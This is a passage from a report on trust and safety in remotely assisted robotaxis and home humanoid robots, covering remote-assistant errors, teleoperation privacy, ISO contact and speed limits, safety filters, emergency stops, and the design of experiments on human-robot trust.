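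The letters also describe the agents' working conditions. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time. Fast answers keep the queue short, but pressure to answer quickly could lead to more wrong answers. The letters include no error rates to test this.

### The school bus in Austin

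All the companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in detail an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 that gives reason to doubt this.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on an undivided road like this one. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

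Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus with its stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, five of them ordinary passenger cars. Nobody was hurt.

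The car had done the right thing before it received help. If the agent had never answered, the car might have waited until the bus retracted its arms, losing perhaps a minute.

The companies' assurance is more convincing for suggested paths than for answers to a car's questions. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect and reject the path if it would hit a cyclist. When the car asks a question because it is unsure what its sensors have detected, it has much less to check the answer against. Nothing was blocking the road in Austin, so a check for obstacles would not have stopped the car.

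How far a car should believe an answer depends on how sure it was beforehand. Suppose a car gives a 70% probability that the bus is loading, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%.

If the car's initial estimate had been 99%, the same answer would lower it only to 67%, and the car should clearly stay stopped. Even 4.5% is far too high a risk when driving on saves a minute and a mistake could kill a child. The car could ask a second agent, and another "No" would reduce the probability from 4.5% to about 0.1% if the two agents' errors were independent, but they might not be if both agents were looking at the same poor picture.

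Investigators have not said why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow link had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against using overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain the answer, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the bus's arms were still out when the car drove on.

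The NTSB's account was still marked preliminary in September 2026. Federal regulators had been looking into Waymo's behaviour around school buses since October 2025, and in December the company announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. In November 2026 the regulators opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations. It also asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

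Remote staff can also be useful when the car has not requested help. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in the same Michigan town called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Remote drivers need a permit, while remote assistants need only a driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The state had originally proposed permits for both. The lighter treatment of assistants makes sense if the vehicle catches their mistakes, but the car in Austin failed to catch an assistant's mistake.

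The January draft also required companies to train and certify assistants for each type of request, and to explain how they decide how many to have available. It did not set a number, but state legislators tried to set one in a separate bill, SB 1246. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill first required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, and an amendment changed this to one for every five. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, the amended ratio would mean 600 people on duty instead of 70.

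A fixed ratio of remote staff to cars is a crude way to prevent another backlog. With one person for every five cars, staff would be idle for most of an ordinary day if each car needed only a few seconds of help an hour. But one person might still be too few if all five cars stopped at a dark junction.

The governor signed SB 1246 in September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) mentions no staffing ratio in the final law. Companies will instead need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could take place at once. This is closer to the problem in San Francisco, but communications capacity may mean only the network, in which case the requirement would not ensure that enough staff are free to answer.

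The law also covers cars that nobody can move remotely. Companies must send local technicians to vehicles that block traffic or emergency access, and a city can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, whereas one response during the power cut took almost an hour.

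Legal 500 and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarise the new reporting requirements as covering stalled vehicles, system failures and technicians' response times. The requirements do not appear to cover how often remote staff help a vehicle that keeps going. Markey has promised a federal bill with its own reporting requirements.

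### Humanoids in the home

Home robots and robotaxis usually need different kinds of remote help. A robotaxi can often stop and wait for one answer, but a humanoid that has never loaded a dishwasher may need a person to guide its hands through the entire job.

1X, which makes humanoid robots for the home, offered teleoperation when it opened orders for its robot NEO in October 2025. If NEO has not learned a chore, a 1X employee can put on a virtual-reality headset, look through the robot's cameras and move its arms. When 1X demonstrated NEO to The Wall Street Journal before the launch, an operator controlled it for every chore, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes.

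Fan-out shows why such a service is expensive. If a robot needs an operator for 40 minutes of every hour, one person can look after 60/40, or 1.5 robots. To reach a fan-out of 20, the company would have to cut those 40 minutes to 3. One way is to train the robot on what the operators do. Motional already uses agent-reviewed paths as training data so that its cars will need less help.

Home robots also raise a harder privacy problem. Motional's agents can use only the car's exterior cameras and have no access to images or sound from the cabin, but an operator loading a dishwasher through a robot has to see the kitchen. 1X said that owners would be able to choose when an operator could connect, put rooms off limits, and have people blurred in the image. Blurring hides faces, but a letter or a box of medicine on the counter may reveal just as much. Guests and children may also appear on camera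 without having agreed to it.

Companies should not treat an owner's consent to one session as consent to keep the recording. May Mobility says it does not keep the raw data it streams to its agents after a session ends. That would be a good default for a home robot, but a company that wants to train the robot on those sessions would need to keep the data. Owners therefore need a separate choice about each use.

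### Hidden control and what customers learn

People judge a robot by what they see it do, so they can badly misjudge it if they don't know a person is controlling it. Humans helped Tesla's humanoids mingle with guests at a company event in 2024. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, also describes a video of a Tesla robot that copied its operator taking off a headset and then fell over. Viewers who thought these robots were autonomous would have been judging mostly the operators' skills.

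Suppose a home robot puts away dishes safely 60% of the time by itself and 95% of the time when a person controls it. If the company quietly uses an operator for seven jobs out of ten, the owner sees a success rate of

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

If the owner's break-even reliability is 75%, the robot is worth using while operators are available. The owner's trust in the service is accurate, but their trust in the robot alone is 24.5 points too high. The difference matters when the internet connection fails, the operators go home or the company ends the service, because the robot is then no longer worth using.

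Labelling each job as autonomous or remotely controlled would help, but it would not be enough if operators take the hard jobs. A robot might succeed at 95% of the jobs it does alone because they all involve plastic cups. An owner who sees that record may let it handle wine glasses alone, although a remote operator has always handled them before. The label should therefore also state the kind of task, and companies should test the robot alone on some of the hard tasks, somewhere a broken glass does no harm.

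Confusion can also make people trust a machine too little. Sims wrote that Waymo's cars switch control to remote drivers and later corrected this, but the headline still suggests that people in the Philippines do much of the driving. A reader who believed it would underrate the cars, and might worry about connection delays when the more realistic danger is a wrong answer from a remote agent. Waymo could correct this impression more convincingly if it published how often its agents' input changes what a car does.

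The Pepper study by Fallahi and colleagues suggests, however, that disclosure may not change what people do. A small light that comes on when an operator connects is still worth having, because the owner can then see that someone may be watching. To judge whether the robot can manage alone, the owner also needs to know which parts of the job the operator did.

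## Physical limits, safety filters and emergency stops

A home robot may hit someone because its owner trusts it too much or its remote operator notices a problem too late. The harm then depends on how heavy, fast and hard the robot is. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that smooth shapes, low inertia and yielding materials make an impact less severe if collision avoidance fails. A robot that looks soft can still injure someone if a heavy arm is moving fast under its padding.

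### Contact limits

The best-known limits on how hard a robot may touch a person come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization. It sets a maximum force and pressure for each of 29 parts of the body, based largely on a University of Mainz project in which researchers pressed on those parts of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq cites a maximum force of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. The limits for a bump that lasts less than half a second are at least twice those for a hand or arm that the robot has trapped.

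A force limit is hard to apply directly, because by the time the robot measures the force it has already hit someone. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how engineers turn it into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue. The highest safe speed at impact is

v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H),

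where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is the mass of the body part that can recoil. The specification estimates m_R as half the robot's moving mass plus whatever it is carrying.

Suppose a robot arm with 20 kg of moving parts and no load bumps into a person's forearm. The robot arm's effective mass is 10 kg, and the specification counts a forearm as 2 kg. If the tissue has a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and the force limit for brief contact is 280 newtons, the robot arm may move at up to 1.08 m/s. If the forearm is trapped against a table, the force limit drops to 140 newtons and the forearm cannot recoil, so the term for its mass, 1/m_H, drops out of the formula. The maximum permitted speed is then 0.22 m/s.

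The specification accounts for trapping only by lowering the force limit, which would allow 0.54 m/s in this example. Zanella and colleagues recommend also leaving the recoil out of the calculation. In their version, cutting the robot arm's moving parts from 20 kg to 5 kg doubles the safe speed for a trapped forearm but raises it by only 22% for a free one.

These limits may be too high for a child or a frail person, because the volunteers were healthy adults. The estimate of the robot's effective mass is usually cautious, but in some arm positions it is too low, which makes the calculated speed too high. The force limits also assume a contact area of about 1 cm². A blunt surface that touches 2 cm² of skin allows twice the speed, while a narrow edge allows much less.

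A robot arm that meets every force limit might still cut somebody if it is holding a knife. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether a weak, inherently safe robot is still acceptable if its job is to handle a knife.

### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 revision reflects Nelson Shea's point. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the revision adopts the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged but replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". A company therefore has to assess the whole job, including the tool and the object in the gripper, and cannot assume the job is safe because the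 arm is gentle.

The revision also creates a class of very weak robots. Class I robots have an arm weighing no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm/s. All other robots are in Class II. Performance levels from a to e grade how reliably a safety function works. Safety functions in Class I need only level b, while those in Class II generally need level d. The speed limit makes Class I impractical for many jobs, since the arm would take at least four seconds to move one metre.

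Manufacturers must now assess cyber threats too. A speed limit in software is little protection if an intruder can change it over the network.

### Keeping a distance

A faster or stronger robot can avoid contact by slowing down or stopping whenever someone comes near, an approach called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must keep enough distance to allow for everything that happens between a sensor detecting the person and the robot stopping. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* shows how to calculate this distance for a robot arm monitored by a laser scanner.

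Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to brake at a steady rate.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
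| Allowance for an outstretched arm | assumed | 0.20 |
| Error in the measured positions | assumed | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.14 |

More than half of the total comes from the person's own movement. If a child ran at 3 m/s instead, the distance would grow to 1.70 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres at walking speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that engineers must use the worst-case reaction time. They must treat an AI vision system that usually takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.3 as if it always took 0.3.

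A robot that stops for everything that moves wastes time when it shares a space with other robots and automated vehicles. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes telling people and machines apart, so that the robot keeps the full distance only from people. This adds the risk that the robot comes too close to a person it has mistaken for a vehicle.

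A robot that kept 1.14 metres from everyone would hardly ever move in a small kitchen. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that people cannot work with them. A home robot will probably have to keep its distance when it moves fast and rely on the contact limits when it works close to someone.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command from the planning program before it reaches the motors. It passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones only as much as needed to make them safe. This suits robots whose movements come from a large AI model, because the filter works the same way however the model generated the movement.

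A common design uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Take a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. If d is the distance between them, the barrier function is the remaining margin,

h = d − 0.5.

The filter lets the margin shrink only at a rate proportional to its size:

rate at which h shrinks ≤ α × h.

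If α is 1 per second and the person is standing still, the robot's approach speed v must satisfy

v ≤ d − 0.5.

The robot may therefore approach at 1.5 m/s from 2 metres away and at 0.3 m/s from 0.8 metres. If the planner commands 1 m/s, the filter allows it at 2 metres and cuts it to 0.3 m/s at 0.8 metres. A robot that starts 2 metres away and always moves as fast as the filter allows would keep getting closer to the limit without crossing it. It would be 1.05 metres from the person after one second, 0.70 after two and 0.57 after three.

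A larger α saves time but leaves less room for error. With α at 3 per second, the robot could still be moving at 0.9 m/s when it is 0.8 metres away, and would have to brake much harder.

### How filters fail

A safety filter's mathematical guarantee holds only if the filter's information and assumptions are right. Kim and colleagues make the same point about safe control in general, where guarantees apply only to the motion that engineers have modelled.

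The measured distance may be wrong. If the sensors place the person 0.3 metres too far away, the robot will come within 0.2 metres of them while the filter still calculates a positive margin. If a cupboard door hides the person completely, the filter has no distance to check.

The model of the robot may also be wrong. The rule above assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but a heavy robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 2.25 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. If it began to brake 2 metres from the person, it would hit them at 0.5 m/s, even though the filter had approved its speed. Engineers can prevent this by including braking in the barrier function, provided they know how well the robot brakes with a full load on a wet floor.

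People's movements are harder to model than a robot's brakes. Suppose the robot is 0.8 metres from a person and approaching at the permitted 0.3 m/s. If the filter treats the person as stationary but they step towards the robot at 1 m/s, the margin of 0.3 metres is gone in less than a quarter of a second. The Uber car in Tempe made a similar error when its software predicted that the woman crossing the road would stay still or move along the next lane.

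Even a filter with perfect information can have no safe command available. With the person approaching at 1 m/s, the rule becomes v ≤ 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so the robot has to back away at 0.7 m/s or faster. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the rule. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend planning movements with safety in mind from the start, because a filter that acts only at the last moment may brake abruptly or find no solution. In this example, a robot that had stayed away from the wall would have had room to back away.

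They also suggest using a pessimistic estimate to allow for uncertainty. For each possible movement, the robot predicts a safety margin low enough that the true margin should fall below it in no more than, say, 5% of trials. The robot makes the movement only if this pessimistic margin is above zero, and otherwise switches to a fallback that engineers have defined in advance. Like a confidence display, the estimate needs to be checked against actual outcomes. A 5% rate may be far too lenient near people, since a robot that made 200 such movements a day, each with a pessimistic margin just above zero, could cross the safety limit ten times a day.

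### Emergency stops and fallback states

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes three kinds of stop in the revised ISO 10218. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, and it must end every dangerous movement. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a scanner detects someone inside the safe distance. The revision adds a normal stop for routine use, such as at the end of a shift, and this stop must not make the robot drop its load. Workers who have a normal stop are less likely to use the emergency button for routine shutdowns.

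The default reliability level is higher for the protective stop (level d) than for the emergency stop (level c). This makes sense if the emergency stop is only a backup. It works only when a person notices the danger and reaches the button, and by then a fast arm may already have hit someone.

Stopping a robot does not always make it safe. An arm that loses power may sag under its own weight, so the revision requires manufacturers to ensure the arm holds a safe position. An arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table may keep the hand trapped, so someone needs a way to free it. In a monitored standstill, the motors can stay on while the safety system checks that the robot does not move.

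A walking robot has a worse problem, because it stays upright only while its motors constantly correct its balance. If someone cuts the power, it falls. If the centre of mass of a 60 kg humanoid drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 400 joules, about 70 times the energy of the robot arm in the forearm example at its limit of 1.08 m/s. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but a contact limit designed for a gentle bump would not protect them.

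The robot therefore needs a fallback state that it can reach under its own power. Tau Robotics, which sends humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco, has its remote technicians trigger a safety mode in which the robot lies down, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Lying down is better than collapsing, but it takes time and floor space, and it depends on the robot's motors, battery and balance. The technician cannot trigger the safety mode if the connection drops, so the robot should also be able to start it on its own.

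A humanoid robot can still be dangerous when it is lying down. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that a humanoid trying to get up may thrash around and hit anyone close by. It would be safer for the robot to stay down until someone confirms the area is clear.

No single fallback is right for every fault. A robot that can still balance after its camera fails could stand still. One with a failing leg motor might crouch while it still can, and one on a staircase may have no good option. Pagliarani and colleagues want fallback behaviour to be simple and recognisable, so that people nearby know what is happening and can get out of the way.

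### Standards for walking robots

ISO 25785-1 will be the first ISO safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to the proposal ISO circulated, no existing standard fully covers these robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover factories.

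The standard is still at an early stage. By June 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to committee members for comment. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and hope to publish around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, plans to adopt the ISO standard as a European and German standard.

The draft applies only to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, so it will not cover the robots in this report that work in people's homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it would not cover a remotely driven humanoid even in a factory. A separate second part, on using these robots safely in particular jobs, is to follow.

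ISO 10218 has a similar boundary. Its second part does not apply to household products, healthcare or places open to the public (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482 covers homes, and a separate draft, ISO 21260, would set contact limits for machines of all kinds, including care and domestic robots. But ISO's *Safety of machinery* describes limits only for the body up to the shoulders, which leaves out the head. A small child's head may be level with a robot's hands.

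### Machinery law in the European Union

Standards are voluntary, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation is legally binding. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation addresses software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI.

A robot that uses AI to detect people would also have come under the technical rules of the EU's AI Act. To avoid overlapping rules, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery out of the part of the Act where those rules apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements apply, manufacturers must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements, but for up to a year and a half there may be no detailed rules for AI that performs a safety function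 in a machine.

Standards still matter legally because a company that follows an officially listed one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed the revised ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, and it repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027. Unless the Commission lists the standard again under the new regulation, manufacturers will have had this presumption for less than five months.

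### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can hand someone the wrong medicine while moving slowly and gently, at a safe distance from everyone else. Force limits, safety filters and fallback behaviors for falls would not prevent this, because the danger depends on what the object is and who receives it.

Kim and colleagues call this semantic safety. It covers dangerous instructions, goals the robot has misunderstood and conditions it has left out, such as an allergy. The harm may come much later than the mistake. If a robot fills a pill box on Monday and puts the wrong tablets in Thursday's compartment, nothing will seem wrong until Thursday.

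Kim and colleagues found that researchers test for such hazards in several disconnected ways. Some screen the robot's plan before it moves. Others run the whole task and count only the runs in which the robot succeeds without doing anything unsafe. Still others test whether a monitor detects a failure in progress and whether the robot can recover. Kim and colleagues conclude that there are too few safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects, and that capability benchmarks are no substitute. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that most concentrate on physical safety.

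A high task success rate can hide safety errors. Suppose a robot delivers a packet of medicine in 95 of 100 trials, but 5 of those packets are meant for someone else. Its success rate is 95% if researchers count all deliveries and 90% if they count only safe ones. Screening the robot's plan would not catch this error if the plan was correct but the robot picked up the wrong packet. A fair test also needs many harmless requests, because a robot that refused to handle any medicine would get a perfect score on the dangerous requests.

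Ruling out rare errors also takes many trials. If giving someone the wrong medicine does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct delivery does good, the break-even reliability is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. Researchers would need about 3,000 deliveries in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the robot had reached it.

Adding a check that does not depend on the robot's judgement may be easier. The robot could scan the barcode on each packet and release the packet only if the barcode matches the prescription. If the vision model misidentified a packet, the robot could still pick up the wrong one, but the gripper would not open. Such a check requires a designer to have anticipated the hazard, which is realistic for medicine but much less so for everything else in a house.

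## How to run experiments with these robots safely

No designer can foresee every hazard in a house, so researchers have to find some of them by watching people use robots. Trust is especially hard to study because it matters only when someone could lose something if the robot fails, but researchers must not expose participants to much risk. A person can let a robot keep handling foam blocks without trusting it at all, because dropping one does no harm.

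*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) describes some substitutes for real danger, such as paying a bonus for good results, awarding points in a game, or deceiving participants into believing they are at risk. Even points can matter to people. In one laboratory game, participants made their own leaderboard and asked to play again without pay. But the paper warns against applying results from low-stakes experiments to high-stakes situations.

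Researchers can use a bonus to reproduce the break-even reliability of a dangerous job by setting the reward for a success and the penalty for a failure in the same proportion as in the real job. But a bonus doesn't make people afraid of being burned by hot soup, and that fear may change how closely they watch the robot.

### From simulation to unsupervised use

Researchers can limit the danger by starting where a failure cannot hurt anyone and moving to riskier settings as evidence builds up.

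| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show | What should be true before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, video or screen simulation | Whether people understand the robot, and which of many conditions seem to matter | Physical effort, fear, the robot's real faults | The effect is large enough to matter, and the robot's planned movements stay within safe limits |
| Virtual reality | How people move and where they look in a dangerous scene | Weight, contact, the robot's real faults | People behave similarly with the virtual and real robot in a harmless task |
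| Real robot in a laboratory | Reactions to real motion, noise and delay | Visitors, clutter, months of use | The robot has done the whole task many times with nobody near it, and every stop works |
| Supervised field trial | Behaviour in real surroundings, with bystanders | What people do when no expert is watching | The safety operator rarely has to act, and the record supports the failure rate the job requires |
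| Unsupervised use | Long-term reliance and rare failures | Clear causes, because nobody controls the conditions | – |

Simulation is cheap enough that researchers can test many conditions at once. For example, the virtual comparison of shepherding and handoffs that Wagner describes also varied whether the robot had made an earlier mistake and whether a crowd was fleeing. Simulation also works well for testing whether people understand a robot. Wagner reports that people interpreted a robot's directions about equally well from a virtual model, a video and a physical robot. But his laboratory got mixed results when it used physical experiments to check its simulated evacuations, and the 2016 evacuation contradicted the earlier simulations.

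Trust scores can agree even when people behave differently. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) had 28 people protect computer servers from intruders and overheating while robots patrolled the server rooms and sent alerts. Half did this on a screen and half in two real campus buildings. The virtual version copied the buildings' floor plans and matched each person's walking speed to their real one.

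Neither trust scores nor performance differed significantly. However, people in the real buildings mostly stayed in a monitoring room, wanted to see intruders for themselves, and described the robots as tools such as cameras or pagers. People in the simulation went on patrol, saw the robots as assistants, and trusted them because their alerts were accurate. A designer who relied on the simulation might have predicted the average trust score correctly but misjudged how people would use the robots. With 14 people in each group, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference in trust of half a standard deviation.

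A virtual reality headset may reproduce an encounter with a real robot better than a screen does. In *Virtual reality check*, 30 people each followed a guide robot in virtual reality, on a screen or in person. Average trust ratings were similar, at 79 out of 100 in virtual reality, 82 on a screen and 84 with the real robot. But compared with people following the real robot, those using a screen initially stayed 1.24 metres farther behind, and those in virtual reality only 0.24 metres.

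In a laboratory, researchers can use a real robot and still make its failures harmless. *RFM-HRI* (2026) used a robotic version of a crash cart, which holds supplies for medical emergencies. The cart contained stand-in items, the participants were not clinicians, and a hidden operator introduced planned failures. This is a safe way to study how people react to a wrong drawer or a confusing instruction, but it can't show how a nurse would react with a patient's life at stake.

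Testing a robot in a public place raises problems that testing in a laboratory does not. In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) list 48 topics to consider before, during and after a trial, based on their own experience and interviews with six other researchers. They recommend testing repeatedly, first in the laboratory and then at the site. A robot with small wheels may move easily across a museum's marble floor but struggle on cobbles. They also note that a robot that stops abruptly can startle passers-by into dodging it, so researchers should test how people react when it stops.

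### What a hidden operator conceals

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden operator controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The researchers can choose when the robot fails and give every participant the same failures. But the operator also corrects problems an autonomous robot would have, such as misheard words, and may do so without noticing.

*Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) describes hidden, trained operators whose complicated controls delayed the robot's responses, especially when a participant interrupted unexpectedly. If participants trusted such a robot less, they would be reacting partly to the operator.

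Researchers can reduce the confusion by reporting what the operator did. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) follows guidelines by Riek, which cover the operator's role and errors as well as the robot's abilities. The researchers repeated trials in which the robot malfunctioned. Repeating them is reasonable when comparing ways to control an arm, but a study of trust should keep the original trials, because participants saw the malfunction and may have changed their minds about the robot.

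Heron and Lau used no hidden operator in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*. At Laurentian University in Canada, 29 people played a detective game with Misty II, a small social robot. AI software handled the conversation and tracked the game's progress, and the researcher left the room. In the first task, participants had five minutes to identify one of 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the second, they had ten minutes to locate a missing robot using computer logs. Misty did not have the answer to the second task and could only give general advice.

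For 16 people, the robot was responsive, offering encouragement and help when its software inferred that they were struggling. For the other 13, it was neutral and did little beyond answering questions and checking in after long silences.

In five sessions, speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. The conversation stalled and participants skipped parts of the game. Heron and Lau left these sessions out of their main analysis, which gave the following results for the other 24:

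| Result | Neutral robot | Responsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as experienced during the task (0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| Trust as a judgement of performance (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Named the right suspect | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant, but neither difference in accuracy was. When Heron and Lau put the five failed sessions back, the responsive robot's estimated advantage in experienced trust fell from 15 points to 7, with a plausible range from −2 to 17. (These estimates adjust for participants' attitudes to robots and whether they were native English speakers.)

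Leaving out the failed sessions makes sense when testing whether a responsive manner raises trust when conversation works. But the robot will also fail to understand some customers, so a prediction of how much customers would trust it should include all 29 participants. The exclusions may also have biased the comparison, since they removed 3 of the 13 people with the neutral robot and only 2 of the 16 with the responsive one.

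Five failures in 29 sessions is 17%, though with so few sessions the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 36%. A hidden operator would probably have kept most of these conversations going, which would have concealed the robot's most serious weakness. The failures may also have affected some people much more than others. In several sessions, the researcher had trouble communicating with the participant before the robot was involved. A robot like this could be reliable for fluent English speakers but useless for people who speak less English.

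The study had real failures but almost no risk. Everyone received a $15 gift card, and there was no penalty for accusing the wrong suspect. Assignment to the two versions was only partly random, because people who replaced no-shows took the next free slot.

### Staged emergencies and virtual reality

Some researchers have staged emergencies to create a sense of danger. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that volunteers in the 2016 evacuation did not know the true nature of the research, and that the university's fire safety office supported it. In a later staged alarm, Nayyar and colleagues paid people $50 and told them they would interact with a robot, but not that a smoke alarm would sound. An ethics board had approved the plan, only the participant and the experimenters were present, and the researchers explained the purpose afterwards. Of the 14 people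 in the condition they analysed, 12 followed the robot.

Wagner describes a dilemma in staging emergencies for experiments. Participants may panic and get hurt if the emergency is convincing, but nobody can be sure that the results apply to a real one if it isn't. He also advises finishing the experiment within a few days, because word spreads quickly around a university. Consent is another problem, because people can't agree in advance to a fright they don't know about.

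Virtual reality lets people take part in evacuation experiments without the danger of running down a smoky staircase. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a session that begins with a real robot. Participants then put on a headset and see a copy of the same room and robot. They tour virtual university buildings, wearing special footwear that lets them walk while seated, and learn that they may leave by any exit. After the robot has made two obvious navigation errors, a simulated fire or shooting begins. The researchers explain the experiment at the end.

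Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, handle consent better than a staged fire can. They tell participants that a program will choose events that could happen on a campus, possibly including life-threatening emergencies, so people know what they might face without knowing whether it will happen. They also include a control condition, missing from the 2016 evacuation, in which the robot announces the emergency and switches itself off, to see what people do without its advice.

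A virtual emergency can still distress people. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), a quarter of the 102 people surveyed said the experience felt more than slightly dangerous. Holbrook and colleagues are adding suits that use electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt. The suits would raise the stakes, but they would also bring back some of the physical harm that virtual reality was meant to avoid.

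Holbrook and colleagues say that their participants take the virtual crisis seriously and behave as people did in earlier physical studies. Those emergencies were also staged, so the agreement shows only that people behave similarly in virtual and physical simulations. Nayyar and Wagner argue that simulation can help researchers find the most promising ideas but cannot completely replace in-person experiments.

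### A protocol for a kitchen study

Suppose researchers want to know whether people notice that a mobile robot arm is less reliable in a cluttered kitchen. Forty participants each watch it try to put away 40 cups in a laboratory kitchen, 20 cups with a tidy counter and 20 with a cluttered one. For each cup, participants can let the robot act or press a button to do the job themselves. The researchers program 1 failure with the tidy counter and 7 with the cluttered one, for success rates of 95% and 65%.

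Before each set of 20, participants say how many times they expect the robot to succeed. They start with an $8 bonus on top of their basic pay, gain 30 cents for each success, lose 90 cents for each failure, and gain nothing when they take over. Letting the robot act therefore breaks even if it succeeds 75% of the time. Someone who lets the robot act only in the tidy kitchen gains $4.80, while someone who always lets it act gains $2.40. The largest possible loss is $7.20, so nobody can end up owing money. Because the researchers choose in advance which attempts will fail, they know which failures each participant prevented.

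The team begins with a hazard analysis. *EHAZOP* (2024) builds on HAZOP ("hazard and operability"), an established safety engineering method. For each step of the task, the team asks what would happen if the step went too far, came too late, took place somewhere else or did not happen at all.

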